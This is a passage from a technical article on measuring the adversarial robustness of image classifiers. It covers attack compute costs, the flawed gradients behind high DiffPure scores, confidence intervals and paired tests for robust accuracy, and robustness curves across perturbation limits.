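| JSMA | 0.8–1.0 | 8.4–13.6 | 23–38 hours |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.3–0.4 | 10.4–12.0 | 29–33 hours |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 50.0–51.2 | 225 | 26 days |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 68.8–74.5 | 367–426 | 42–49 days |

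The eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, counting each target separately, took a total of about 21 minutes per image. At that rate, 100 images take 36 hours and the full test set would take 149 days. The four L∞ and L0 runs account for 97% of the time. Xu and colleagues could have run FGSM and BIM on the full test set in under an hour, but they used the same 100 images for every attack so that they could compare the attacks on equal terms. As a result, the scores for the fast attacks are as imprecise as those for the slow ones.

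The two lists also show that a time in seconds means little without the machine and code that produced it. FGSM computes one gradient in both, on the same dataset and the same model of card, yet it took 0.0017 seconds in DEEPSEC and 0.02 seconds in the evaluation by Xu and colleagues, about twelve times as long. Carlini-Wagner L2 took more than three times as long there. Network size is one likely reason. Xu and colleagues used a DenseNet, a deep network, on CIFAR-10, and FGSM took a tenth of the time on their seven-layer MNIST network. Batch size could easily account for some of the remaining difference.

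In an earlier note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), the same team, Xu, Evans and Qi, ran the three Carlini-Wagner attacks, each in targeted and untargeted form, on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. They chose 1,000 because the L∞ and L0 attacks took around two minutes per image. If both forms took that long, those two attacks alone needed about five and a half days per dataset. The team later tested more kinds of attack, a third dataset and a larger CIFAR-10 network, and cut the sample to 100.

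In the note they also reduced the L2 attack from 10,000 optimiser steps to 1,000, to match the other two attacks. Unlike testing fewer images, running fewer steps tends to make a defence look stronger than it is. The shorter attack still succeeded on at least 99.9% of images on the undefended networks, so it was long enough for those, but it may not be long enough against a defence.

All these times are now out of date. Current data-centre cards have at least ten times the 8 GB of memory on a GTX 1080, so they can handle much larger batches, and they do far more arithmetic per second. If new hardware and properly batched code together gave a fifty-fold speed-up, Carlini-Wagner L2, starting from DEEPSEC's speed, would finish all 10,000 images in ten minutes, L-BFGS in five hours, and the slowest L0 attack by Xu and colleagues in about a day. Each image is a separate job, so a tester with several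 cards can divide the set between them. Computing time alone therefore doesn't justify a new paper running Carlini-Wagner L2 on only 100 images of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

### Defences that are expensive to attack

Some defences increase the computation needed for each step of any gradient-based attack. A randomised defence changes the image randomly before classifying it, so the gradient from one run partly depends on that run's random change. Testers usually address this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws before each step. With 20 draws per step, a 200-step PGD attack needs 4,000 gradients per image.

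Diffusion purification is also randomised and slow. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise in small steps. The defence adds random noise to the incoming image to mask the attacker's changes. Adding more noise removes more of those changes, but also more of the original image. The diffusion model then removes the noise over a series of steps, and the cleaned image goes to an ordinary classifier.

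DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, comes from Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. With about 100 denoising steps, a full attack on one CIFAR-10 image costs

$$200 \text{ attack steps} \times 20 \text{ draws} \times 100 \text{ denoising steps} = 400{,}000$$

gradients through the denoising network. For 512 images the total is about 205 million, and for the whole test set it is 4 billion. A machine that computes 1,000 of these gradients per second would need 57 hours for the 512 images and 46 days for all 10,000.

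Memory is also an obstacle, because computing a gradient in the normal way requires storing the intermediate results of every denoising step. Memory use therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that they could fit at most 20 steps into 40 GB. At that rate, 100 steps would need about 200 GB.

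### DiffPure's 512 images

Nie, Guo and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the full test set but robust accuracy on a fixed random subset of 512 images, citing the amount of computation the attacks require. They attacked the older defences on the same subset and report that, for most of them, robust accuracy changed little between the subset and the full test set.

Lee and Kim's results provide a check on this. Seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models appear in both papers with almost the same clean accuracy. Lee and Kim's figures for them must come from a larger set, because a single run on 512 images couldn't produce those percentages. The 512-image scores differ from theirs by at most 2.0 points, and by less than one point for five of the seven models. The subset was therefore a reasonable stand-in for the test set, at least for ordinary defences.

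The gradients were a much larger source of error. To avoid the memory problem, Nie, Guo and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats the denoising chain as a continuous process and solves a second equation backwards to recover the gradient. Its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the chain. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. They reported 70.64% robust accuracy with this method at the usual L∞ limit of 8/255.

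Lee and Kim instead replaced the chain with one that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps. This shorter chain fits in memory, so they could compute its gradient directly and use it to attack the full defence. They also used 512 random images, 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step, and averaged over five runs. The table combines results from both papers for DiffPure with the same type of classifier. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, and BPDA is the backward-pass approximation that Athalye and colleagues used against filters.

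| Attack | Gradient through the purifier | Accuracy under attack | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Skipped | 81.4% | Nie, Guo and colleagues |
| PGD with averaged draws | Adjoint method | 74.4% | Lee and Kim |
| AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.6% | Nie, Guo and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | Direct, shorter chain | 63.6% | Lee and Kim |
| PGD with averaged draws | Direct, shorter chain | 46.8% | Lee and Kim |

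The better gradient lowered the PGD score by 27.5 points, more than thirteen times the largest discrepancy from using the subset. Running the original attack on all 10,000 images would have taken about twenty times as much computing time and still produced a score near 70%, so a stronger attack was a better use of that time.

The correction also reversed a ranking. Nie, Guo and colleagues reported that DiffPure scored 5.4 points higher than the best adversarially trained model of the same size that used no extra training data. In Lee and Kim's results, DiffPure's lowest score is 16.5 points below that model's. Other purification defences also scored lower. GDMP, which also uses a diffusion model, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% under PGD with direct gradients.

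Researchers disagree about whether a longer denoising chain makes the defence stronger. Lee and Kim found that more denoising steps, up to their limit of 20, could improve robustness even when the attack used as many steps as the defence. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another diffusion defence, computed gradients through the entire chain, again with 200 steps and 20 draws, and found that the number of denoising steps made no significant difference to DiffPure's robustness. The ADBM result seems the better guide to long chains, because its attack didn't have to substitute a shorter chain. If it is right, a long chain mainly increases the computation needed for the test. With five denoising steps, an attack of this strength takes about as much computation as AutoAttack.

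Other researchers have looked for ways to attack the full defence with less memory or fewer iterations. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks to high memory use, randomness and gradients that vanish or explode along the chain. It reduces memory use by computing the gradient one segment at a time, but must repeat some forward passes to do so. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging over draws can weaken an attack, because different random purifications may need different changes to the image. Their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool. They report that DiffHammer is effective within 10 to 30 iterations, compared with the 200 that Lee and Kim used.

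Wang, Fu and colleagues also object to judging a randomised defence on a single try, since an attacker can submit the same image again. If an adversarial image fools the defence on a share $p$ of random draws, the chance that it works at least once in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An adversarial image that fools the model 10% of the time has a 65% chance of fooling it at least once in ten tries. A test with one try per image would usually count that image as correctly classified. Repeated tries need only forward passes, so they add little compute compared with making the adversarial image.

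Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, also criticise single tries, and they blame inaccurate gradients as well for the high published scores. They conclude that diffusion purification collapses once the test allows for randomness and repeated submissions. Their low-frequency attack makes smooth changes that are hard for a denoiser to remove. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a newer purification defence, ran this attack on CIFAR-10 and measured 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure. That figure isn't comparable with Lee and Kim's 46.8%, because the low-frequency attack doesn't have to stay within 8/255 and instead aims to keep the image looking similar to the original to a human viewer.

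Samples of 512 images have become standard in this line of research. ADBM used 512 CIFAR-10 images and ran its attack three times. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) takes its CIFAR-10 attack settings from DiffPure. For ImageNet, it samples five images from each of 1,000 classes and averages over ten runs. Its attack computes gradients only through the diffusion part of the defence because another part blocks them, which is a bigger concern than the number of images after what happened to DiffPure.

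Compute requirements can also determine which defences researchers test. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applies diffusion purification to recorded speech. Its adaptive test uses BPDA with averaged draws because computing gradients through the denoising chain is demanding. It leaves one competing defence out of that test because each evaluation of that defence takes three diffusion passes. On CIFAR-10, BPDA left DiffPure's accuracy almost 35 points higher than the best direct attack did, though audio detectors may behave differently from image classifiers.

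## How precise a score from 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images is

A defence that withstands an attack on 50 of 100 random images might withstand it on 43 or 56 of another 100. Readers can estimate this variation from the score and the number of images, which is useful because many papers don't report it. Fidel and colleagues, for instance, give no error bars in their results tables. Tests of language models have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing such models, criticises researchers for treating a score as exact when it is a noisy estimate.

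### The standard error

Give each image a score of 1 if the model still classifies it correctly under attack and 0 if it doesn't. If the true robust accuracy is $p$, the average score is $p$. The average squared score is also $p$, because 1 and 0 are their own squares, so the variance of a single score is $p - p^2$, or $p(1-p)$. Averaging over $n$ independent images divides the variance by $n$. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and $p$, is the square root of the result:

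$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The tester doesn't know $p$, so they use the measured score in its place. About 95% of random samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors.

| Images | Margin at a score of 50% | Margin at 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 512 | ±4.3 | ±2.6 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±1.9 |
| 2,500 | ±2.0 | ±1.2 |
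| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±0.6 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. The margin is widest at a score of 50%, so it is close to its widest for many good CIFAR-10 defences, which score between 40% and 70%.

Researchers still use subsets. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 validation examples per model, which gives a margin of error of ±3.1 points for a model that scores about 50%.

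The formula assumes that the tester drew the images at random, so it doesn't cover the bias from taking the first 1,000 images in the MNIST file. Those images appear to come from the harder half of the test set, so using them should make a defence look weaker than it is. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed MNIST from the original collection of scanned handwriting and traced every digit to its writer. They found that high-school students wrote the first 5,001 test images and Census Bureau employees wrote the remaining 4,999, which are very clean. The dataset's web page instead describes the first 5,000 as cleaner, but Yadav and Bottou matched the images themselves, so their account is the better guide.

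### Scores near 0% or 100%

The simple margin fails when the measured success rate is near 0% or 100%. If an attack succeeds on 2 of 100 images, the formula gives a success rate of 2% ± 2.7 points, a range that includes negative rates. If it succeeds on none, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though 100 images can't establish that the true rate is exactly 0%. The formula fails because it substitutes the measured rate for the true one, so a measured rate of 0% makes $p(1-p)$ equal to zero.

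The Wilson interval avoids this by keeping $p$ unknown. It includes every true rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate $\hat p$, where the standard error is the one that $p$ itself would produce. Squaring that condition gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

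| Successes in 100 attempts | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 8 | 2.7% to 13.3% | 4.1% to 15.0% |
| 50 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 40.4% to 59.6% |

Some papers instead use the Clopper-Pearson, or "exact", interval, which contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but is usually wider than necessary. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated robustness-testing tool, is unusual in reporting one. The tool's detector caught 11 of 12 setups known to hide their gradients, and the paper gives an exact interval of 64% to 100% for that rate. Recomputing it gives 61.5% to 99.8%, so the printed lower end is slightly too high. With only 12 cases, the detector could be missing more than a third of such setups.

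There is a shortcut for an attack that never succeeds. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of no successes in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 images the limit is about 3%, for 1,000 it is 0.3%, and for 10,000 it is 0.03%. (The Wilson figure of 3.7% is higher because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end.)

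The direct attack on the collaborative multi-task defence failed on all 100 MNIST images at eight of its nine settings. Its true success rate at each of those eight could therefore still be as high as 3%, or about 300 images in the full test set. Pooling the eight settings, for 0 successes in 800 attempts, would lower this limit to 0.4% only if each setting used different images. Either limit applies only to this attack.

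### The full test set or new images

Sometimes a tester only wants to know what score a defence would have had on all 10,000 test images, perhaps to compare it with a published figure. A sample of 5,000 has then already covered half of the images in question. The finite-population correction multiplies the standard error by

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is 10,000. At a score of 50%, this reduces the margin for 1,000 images only from 3.1 to 2.9 points. For 5,000 images it reduces the margin from 1.4 to 1.0, and for all 10,000 there is no sampling error left.

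The full test set is only a sample when the goal is to estimate accuracy on new images. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide to testing language models, treats test questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions. By the same reasoning, a score of 50% on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images still has a margin of ±1.0 point. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise says that researchers can ignore the noise from how the questions were chosen if they care only about that specific set, but not if they want to measure the underlying ability.

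Whether a score needs a margin of error depends on the claim. If defence A scores 0.5 points higher than defence B on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, A did better on that test set against that attack, and no margin is needed to say so. A claim about new images does need a margin, because A might do worse than B on another 10,000.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a fixed random quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set and cuts the attack from 100 steps to 40. Its scores are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's for the same models. The corrected margin for 2,500 images at a score of 50% is ±1.7 points, so the choice of images alone could produce the 0.5-point gap. All the models share the same images, so an easy sample would tend to raise all their scores together. The weaker attack would also raise them, and the totals don't show how much each effect contributes.

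DiffPure also scored seven older defences on a shared subset of 512 images. Their scores were within 2.0 points of their scores on a larger set, and the corrected standard error was about 2.1. This agreement is no closer than chance would normally produce, and the seven results aren't seven independent checks because they used the same images.

New images can also differ from the old ones in ways that no formula based on $n$ covers. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new test set that matched the original as closely as they could. With no attack, the accuracy of a broad range of models fell by 4% to 10%. In the follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), one network scored 97.0% on the original test set (interval 96.6% to 97.3%) and 91.4% on the new one. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to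 small natural differences between the two sets of images. They doubt that years of tuning to the old test set caused it, because newer and more accurate models lost less.

MNIST offers a cleaner test because its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the other 50,000. A small, older network misclassified 0.82% of the official test images and 1.08% of the recovered ones, about a third more. Accuracy changed much less than on CIFAR-10, and the new digits came from the same collection as the old ones. All these results are for clean accuracy. Robust accuracy could shift by more or less, since many images that a model classifies correctly under attack may be close to being misclassified.

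### Comparing two defences on the same images

Suppose defence A scores 52% and defence B scores 49%, each on 1,000 images. If the tester drew a separate random set for each, the errors in the two scores are independent, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{1{,}000} + \frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{1{,}000}} = 2.2 \text{ points}.$$

The difference is therefore 3.0 ± 4.4 points, which doesn't rule out B being the better defence.

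Now suppose both defences faced the same 1,000 images, with these results:

| | B correct | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct | 460 | 60 | 520 |
| A wrong | 30 | 450 | 480 |
| Total | 490 | 510 | 1,000 |

The 910 images on which the defences agree don't affect the difference between their scores. McNemar's test uses only the 90 images on which they disagree. If the defences were equally robust, each of these would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The test divides the lead by its standard error under that assumption:

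$$z = \frac{60-30}{\sqrt{60+30}} = 3.2$$

A split at least this uneven would happen about once in 500 tries by chance. The paired margin on the difference is

$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{90 - 30^2/1{,}000}}{1{,}000} = 1.9 \text{ points},$$

so A leads by 3.0 ± 1.9 points. With a separate sample for each defence, the tester would need about 5,600 images per defence to get the same margin. Pairing needs only 1,000 attacks per defence.

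How much pairing helps depends on whether the defences tend to fail on the same images. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,r}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. It is 0.82 in the example above. Two defences that work in very different ways might have a lower correlation, and at zero the paired and unpaired margins are the same.

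A tester can use the same reasoning to choose a sample size in advance. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of shared images is roughly

$$n = \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

where $d$ is the share of images on which exactly one defence fails. If $d$ is 9%, as above, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 800 images and a 1-point difference about 7,100. If $d$ is 25%, the numbers rise to about 2,200 and 19,600, and the second is almost twice the size of the test set. Miller's own worked example needs only 969 questions to detect 3 points, but it assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. These vary less than the right-or-wrong scores in a robustness test, so his figure is too low for many comparisons between defences.

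Two total scores aren't enough to run McNemar's test. For example, Na and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 networks withstood the Carlini-Wagner attack on 27 and 38 of 100 images. Assuming both networks faced the same images, $z$ is 3.3 if the second withstood the attack on every image that the first did, which is strong evidence of a difference. If there was no image on which both withstood the attack, $z$ is only 1.4. Authors can remove this uncertainty by publishing the result for every image.

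When a paper or leaderboard compares many defences, some differences will also arise by luck. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the tolerated error probability by the number of comparisons. Yadav and Bottou show that paired comparisons withstand this correction well. In their example, two classifiers make 200 and 170 errors on 10,000 images. The first alone is wrong on 40 images, and the second alone on 10. At 95% confidence, the second classifier can still be called better even if this is one of 4,545 comparisons. By contrast, after only 50 experiments the interval for the first classifier's error rate widens to 2% ± 0.5 points, which includes the second's 1.7%. Yadav and Bottou think this is why the ranking of MNIST classifiers held up well on the 50,000 recovered digits, although the error rates changed. By their rule, the 60-to-30 split above would remain significant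 as one of about 60 comparisons, enough to compare ten defences with one another.

### Several attacks on the same image

Fidel and colleagues made 1,017 targeted attempts, one for each of nine wrong labels on 113 images. If the attempts were independent, a score of 50% would have a margin of ±3.1 points. But the nine attempts on one image tend to succeed or fail together, so the actual margin is wider.

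Let $m$ be the number of attempts per image and $\rho$ the correlation between any two attempts on the same image. The variance of an image's average score is then $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be with independent attempts. Dividing the total number of attempts by this factor gives the effective sample size. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, it is

$$\frac{1{,}017}{1 + 8 \times 0.5} \approx 203.$$

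The margin is therefore ±6.9 points, more than twice as wide as the naive margin. If every image resisted either all nine targets or none, the effective sample size would be 113 and the margin ±9.2 points.

The tester can get the correct standard error without knowing the correlation, by averaging the nine results for each image and measuring the spread of the 113 independent averages. Another option is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and measures how much the score varies. It must draw whole images, each with all nine results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the equivalent for language models by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

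Miller measured the effect on real language-model tests. One has 2,500 items, made by translating 250 maths questions into several languages. Allowing for the shared questions raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 items were about as informative as 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the same adjustment tripled the standard error.

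A sample of 113 images can also be unusually easy by chance. This seems to have happened with Fidel and colleagues' combined MNIST model, which scored 99% under one targeted attack. If that attack corrected none of the model's mistakes, the model misclassified at most one of the 113 images before the attack, compared with about four in a typical sample. A random sample would include so few mistakes about 7% of the time.

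Images can also be related through their source. Yadav and Bottou found that only 48 people wrote the 4,999 MNIST digits in the second half of the test file, about 104 digits each. If digits by the same person had a correlation of just 0.02 in how well they resist an attack, the 4,999 images would carry about as much information as 1,600 digits each written by a different person. This correlation matters only for claims about new writers, not for the score on the existing test set.

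### Randomness that remains after testing every image

Attacking all 10,000 test images removes the error from using a subset, but a second evaluation can still give a different score. This can happen if the defence is retrained from a different random starting point, or if the attack or the defence is randomised.

Papers that give a ± figure for robust accuracy often show only the variation between training runs. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports 48.12% ± 0.35 under AutoAttack for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where 0.35 is the standard deviation over three runs. The 95% margin for new images would be wider, about ±1.0 point for a single network tested on all 10,000 images. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If scores from different runs follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.18 to 2.2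 points. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists one training method at 44.82% ± 0.09 and another at 43.17% ± 0.34, again over three runs. That is too few runs to show that the first method is more consistent.

*Auto-ART* reports both kinds of uncertainty for one result, how closely two methods agree on the ranking of ten defended models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the result was 0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.03 over five random seeds, but the bootstrap interval ran from 0.71 to 0.93.

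Some of the variation between training runs comes from the limited size of the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same kind of CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times and measured its clean accuracy. The highest and lowest accuracies differed by 1.4 points, and the standard deviation was 0.15 points. He then split the test set in half. The runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their lead was almost all luck. Each run had misclassified slightly different borderline images. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation would be about 0.03 points on an unlimited supply of images. More test images can't reduce this remaining variation, because it reflects real differences between the networks.

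How much of the variation between runs is real depends on the training. When Jordan stopped after four passes through the training data instead of 64, the standard deviation rose to 0.56 points, and errors on individual borderline images could explain only 0.22 points of that. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) found little real variation across 10,000 runs per setting, even with 20 or fewer passes, and attributed this to fast convergence. Neither experiment involved an attack, so adversarially trained networks may behave differently.

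Randomness in the attack usually has little effect on the score of an ordinary defence. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models and found very small differences. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) reports four runs of its attack on each of four CIFAR-10 defences, with standard deviations of about 0.01 percentage points, or one image in 10,000. An attack with consistent results can still be weak, because it may miss the same adversarial examples in every run.

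A randomised defence can classify the same image correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. For defences of this kind, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, reports the mean and standard deviation over five runs. Miller's formula for language models that give varying answers shows how much such repetition helps. If the tester runs each of $n$ images $K$ times, the variance of the average score is

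$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{images}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right)$$

where $V_{\text{images}}$ measures how much images differ in their chance of surviving the attack, and $V_{\text{runs}}$ measures how much the result varies between runs on the same image. More runs reduce only the second term.

*ADBM* attacked its diffusion defence three times on 512 images. Suppose the images' chances of surviving an attack are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so that $V_{\text{images}}$ is 1/12 and $V_{\text{runs}}$ is 1/6. One run on 512 images then has a margin of ±4.3 points. Three runs reduce it to ±3.2, and further runs cannot bring it below ±2.5. If most images nearly always survive or nearly always fail, extra runs help even less, and the margin stays close to ±4.3 points unless the tester adds images.

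## Attacks allowed to change the image by different amounts

A 100% success rate means little without knowing how much the attack could change the image. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner counted a targeted attack as successful whenever it produced the chosen wrong label, however large the change. Their three attacks succeeded every time on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also succeeded every time against defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, so success rate alone shows no benefit from this defence.

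Distillation modestly increased the distances. With randomly chosen target labels, the L2 attack had to change CIFAR-10 images by 0.33 on average without distillation and 0.60 with it. On MNIST the averages were 1.76 and 2.2. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the defence adds almost no value, but a tester who limited L2 changes to 0.5 might have reported a sizeable gain on CIFAR-10 from the same runs.

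Average distance isn't a safe substitute for the success rate, because it usually covers only the successful attempts. Carlini and Wagner compared several loss functions for their L2 attack on MNIST. For the hardest of the nine wrong labels, one version had a lower average change than another (2.93 against 6.03), but it succeeded on only 18% of the images, presumably the easy ones, while the other succeeded on all of them.

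### From distances to a score at a fixed limit

To compare a minimum-distance attack with a fixed-limit one, the tester records a distance $d_i$ for each image: zero if the model misclassifies the image before any attack, otherwise the smallest change among all the successful attempts, or infinity if every attempt failed. Robust accuracy at any limit is then the share of images whose distance is above that limit:

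$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(d_i > \varepsilon)$$

This example uses five images with invented L2 distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5. The model misclassifies the first image even without an attack, so the success rate below covers only the other four.

| Limit ε | Successful attacks within the limit | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
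| 0.25 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 20% |
| No limit | 4 of 4 | 100% | 0% |

The average distance over all five images is 0.56, yet the model gets three of them wrong at a limit of 0.5.

The converted score is still an upper bound, because the attack may miss the smallest change. Carlini and Wagner estimated the error from one source, the choice of how to weight the size of the change against the penalty for the wrong label. Their usual choice came within 5% of the best result 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time. An image with a true distance of 0.45 could therefore have a recorded distance of 0.52 and count as robust at 0.5.

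The conversion also works properly only in the norm that the attack minimises. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (Sharma and Chen, 2018) compared the L2 attack with EAD, a variant that also penalises the L1 distance, the sum of all the changes in pixel values. In one untargeted setting on CIFAR-10, EAD's examples had a smaller average L1 distance than the L2 attack's (6.4 against 10.5) but a larger L∞ distance (0.079 against 0.033). A tester who treated EAD's L∞ distances as the smallest possible would greatly overestimate the model's robustness.

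### Robustness curves and how they cross

Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives a robustness curve. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed these curves for studying robustness without picking a single limit, although they plotted the error rate instead of the accuracy. The accuracy curve starts at clean accuracy when ε is zero. It cannot rise, because a larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does, so a measured curve that rises is a sign of a faulty attack.

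Two defences' curves can cross, so which one scores higher can depend on the limit chosen. Suppose an attack must change half the images by a distance of 1 to fool defence A and the other half by 5, but must change every image by 3 to fool defence B. At a limit of 2, A scores 50% and B scores 100%. At a limit of 4, A still scores 50% and B scores zero.

In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found such crossings among published CIFAR-10 models. They ran PGD on the full test set against small networks with the same architecture but different training. The table gives robust accuracy, converted from the paper's error rates.

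| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (AT) | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound (KW) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin training plus AT (MMR + AT) | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin training for several norms (MMR-UNIV) | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first of the four defences at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. The one-point gap between the bottom two at 8/255 is too small to mean much, but KW goes from five points behind adversarial training to 19 points ahead. All three limits are within the range researchers commonly use. These curves come from PGD with a software library's default settings, so a stronger attack could change where the curves cross, particularly if PGD works better on some networks than on others.

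Testing a handful of limits only partly solves the problem. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite, non-overlapping sets of limits, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers for which one classifier wins at every limit in the first set and the other at every limit in the second. Their construction places some images near one classifier's boundary and the rest near the other's, at alternating distances, so the lead can switch any number of times. Real curves are unlikely to alternate like this, and a few well-spaced limits should catch most large reversals.

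A curve can also reveal a defence that overfits to one limit. Training can produce a high score by pushing the decision boundary just past ε for most images, while giving little protection against larger changes. Risse and colleagues found that the MNIST curve for MMR + AT changes slope near 0.1, the limit used in training, which they read as a possible sign of such overfitting. Of the 22 robustness papers they surveyed from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, twelve gave results for a single limit and only five examined a wide range.

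### A large comparison from 2020

Dong, Fu and colleagues drew such curves for 16 models in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, the version of their benchmark published at the CVPR conference in 2020. Eight of the models were for CIFAR-10, including one ordinary undefended network, and eight were for ImageNet. They counted 15 attacks, treating the direct and transfer versions of the same algorithm as separate. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 random ImageNet images, but did not use MNIST.

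For minimum-distance attacks, Dong and colleagues used the conversion above. For fixed-limit attacks, they searched for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded on each image. With BIM, they used binary search, which lowers the limit after a success and raises it after a failure, and ran 20 iterations at each limit. Ten such trials narrow a range of width 1 to about 0.001 and require 200 gradients per image. For FGSM, they first scanned a series of limits, probably because its single step always has length ε and can overshoot a region where the model is wrong.

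Their main example of a ranking that changes with the limit compares two adversarially trained models: PGD-AT, from Mądry and colleagues, and TRADES, which uses a training loss that balances clean accuracy against robustness. Under direct attack, TRADES had higher accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.05, but PGD-AT had higher accuracy at 0.15. This reversal matters less than the ones Risse and colleagues found, because 0.15 is nearly five times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, at which TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3% under BIM.

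The benchmark's published figures imply that RSE is more accurate than Convex at small limits but less accurate at larger ones. RSE averages a network's predictions over random noise, and Convex is a later version of KW training. With no attack, RSE's accuracy is 86.1% and Convex's is 66.3%. The median distance under BIM is 0.018 for RSE and 0.016 for Convex, so at a limit of 0.017 RSE still classifies more than half the images correctly and Convex fewer than half. At the customary limit of 8/255, however, RSE's accuracy is 23.5% and Convex's is 34.3%, so ranking the two defences by median distance gives the opposite order to ranking them by accuracy at that limit.

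Dong and colleagues found that adversarially trained models were the most robust of those they tested, but the benchmark's rankings are now of historical interest because the models date from around 2019 and the attacks weren't always strong enough. ADP, a defence that trains several networks to make different mistakes, kept 12.2% accuracy at 8/255 under BIM but only 2.4% under 𝒩ATTACK, a query-only attack, so its BIM curve was too high. A full curve from a weak attack overstates robustness just as a single score from that attack does.

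### No exchange rate between norms

If one team reports 60% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 8/255 and another reports 60% at an L2 limit of 0.5, the two defences can't be ranked from these results, because each limit allows changes that the other forbids. The L2 limit allows a single colour value to change by 0.5, about sixteen times the L∞ limit, while the L∞ limit allows an L2 distance of up to $\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 8/255 = 1.74$.

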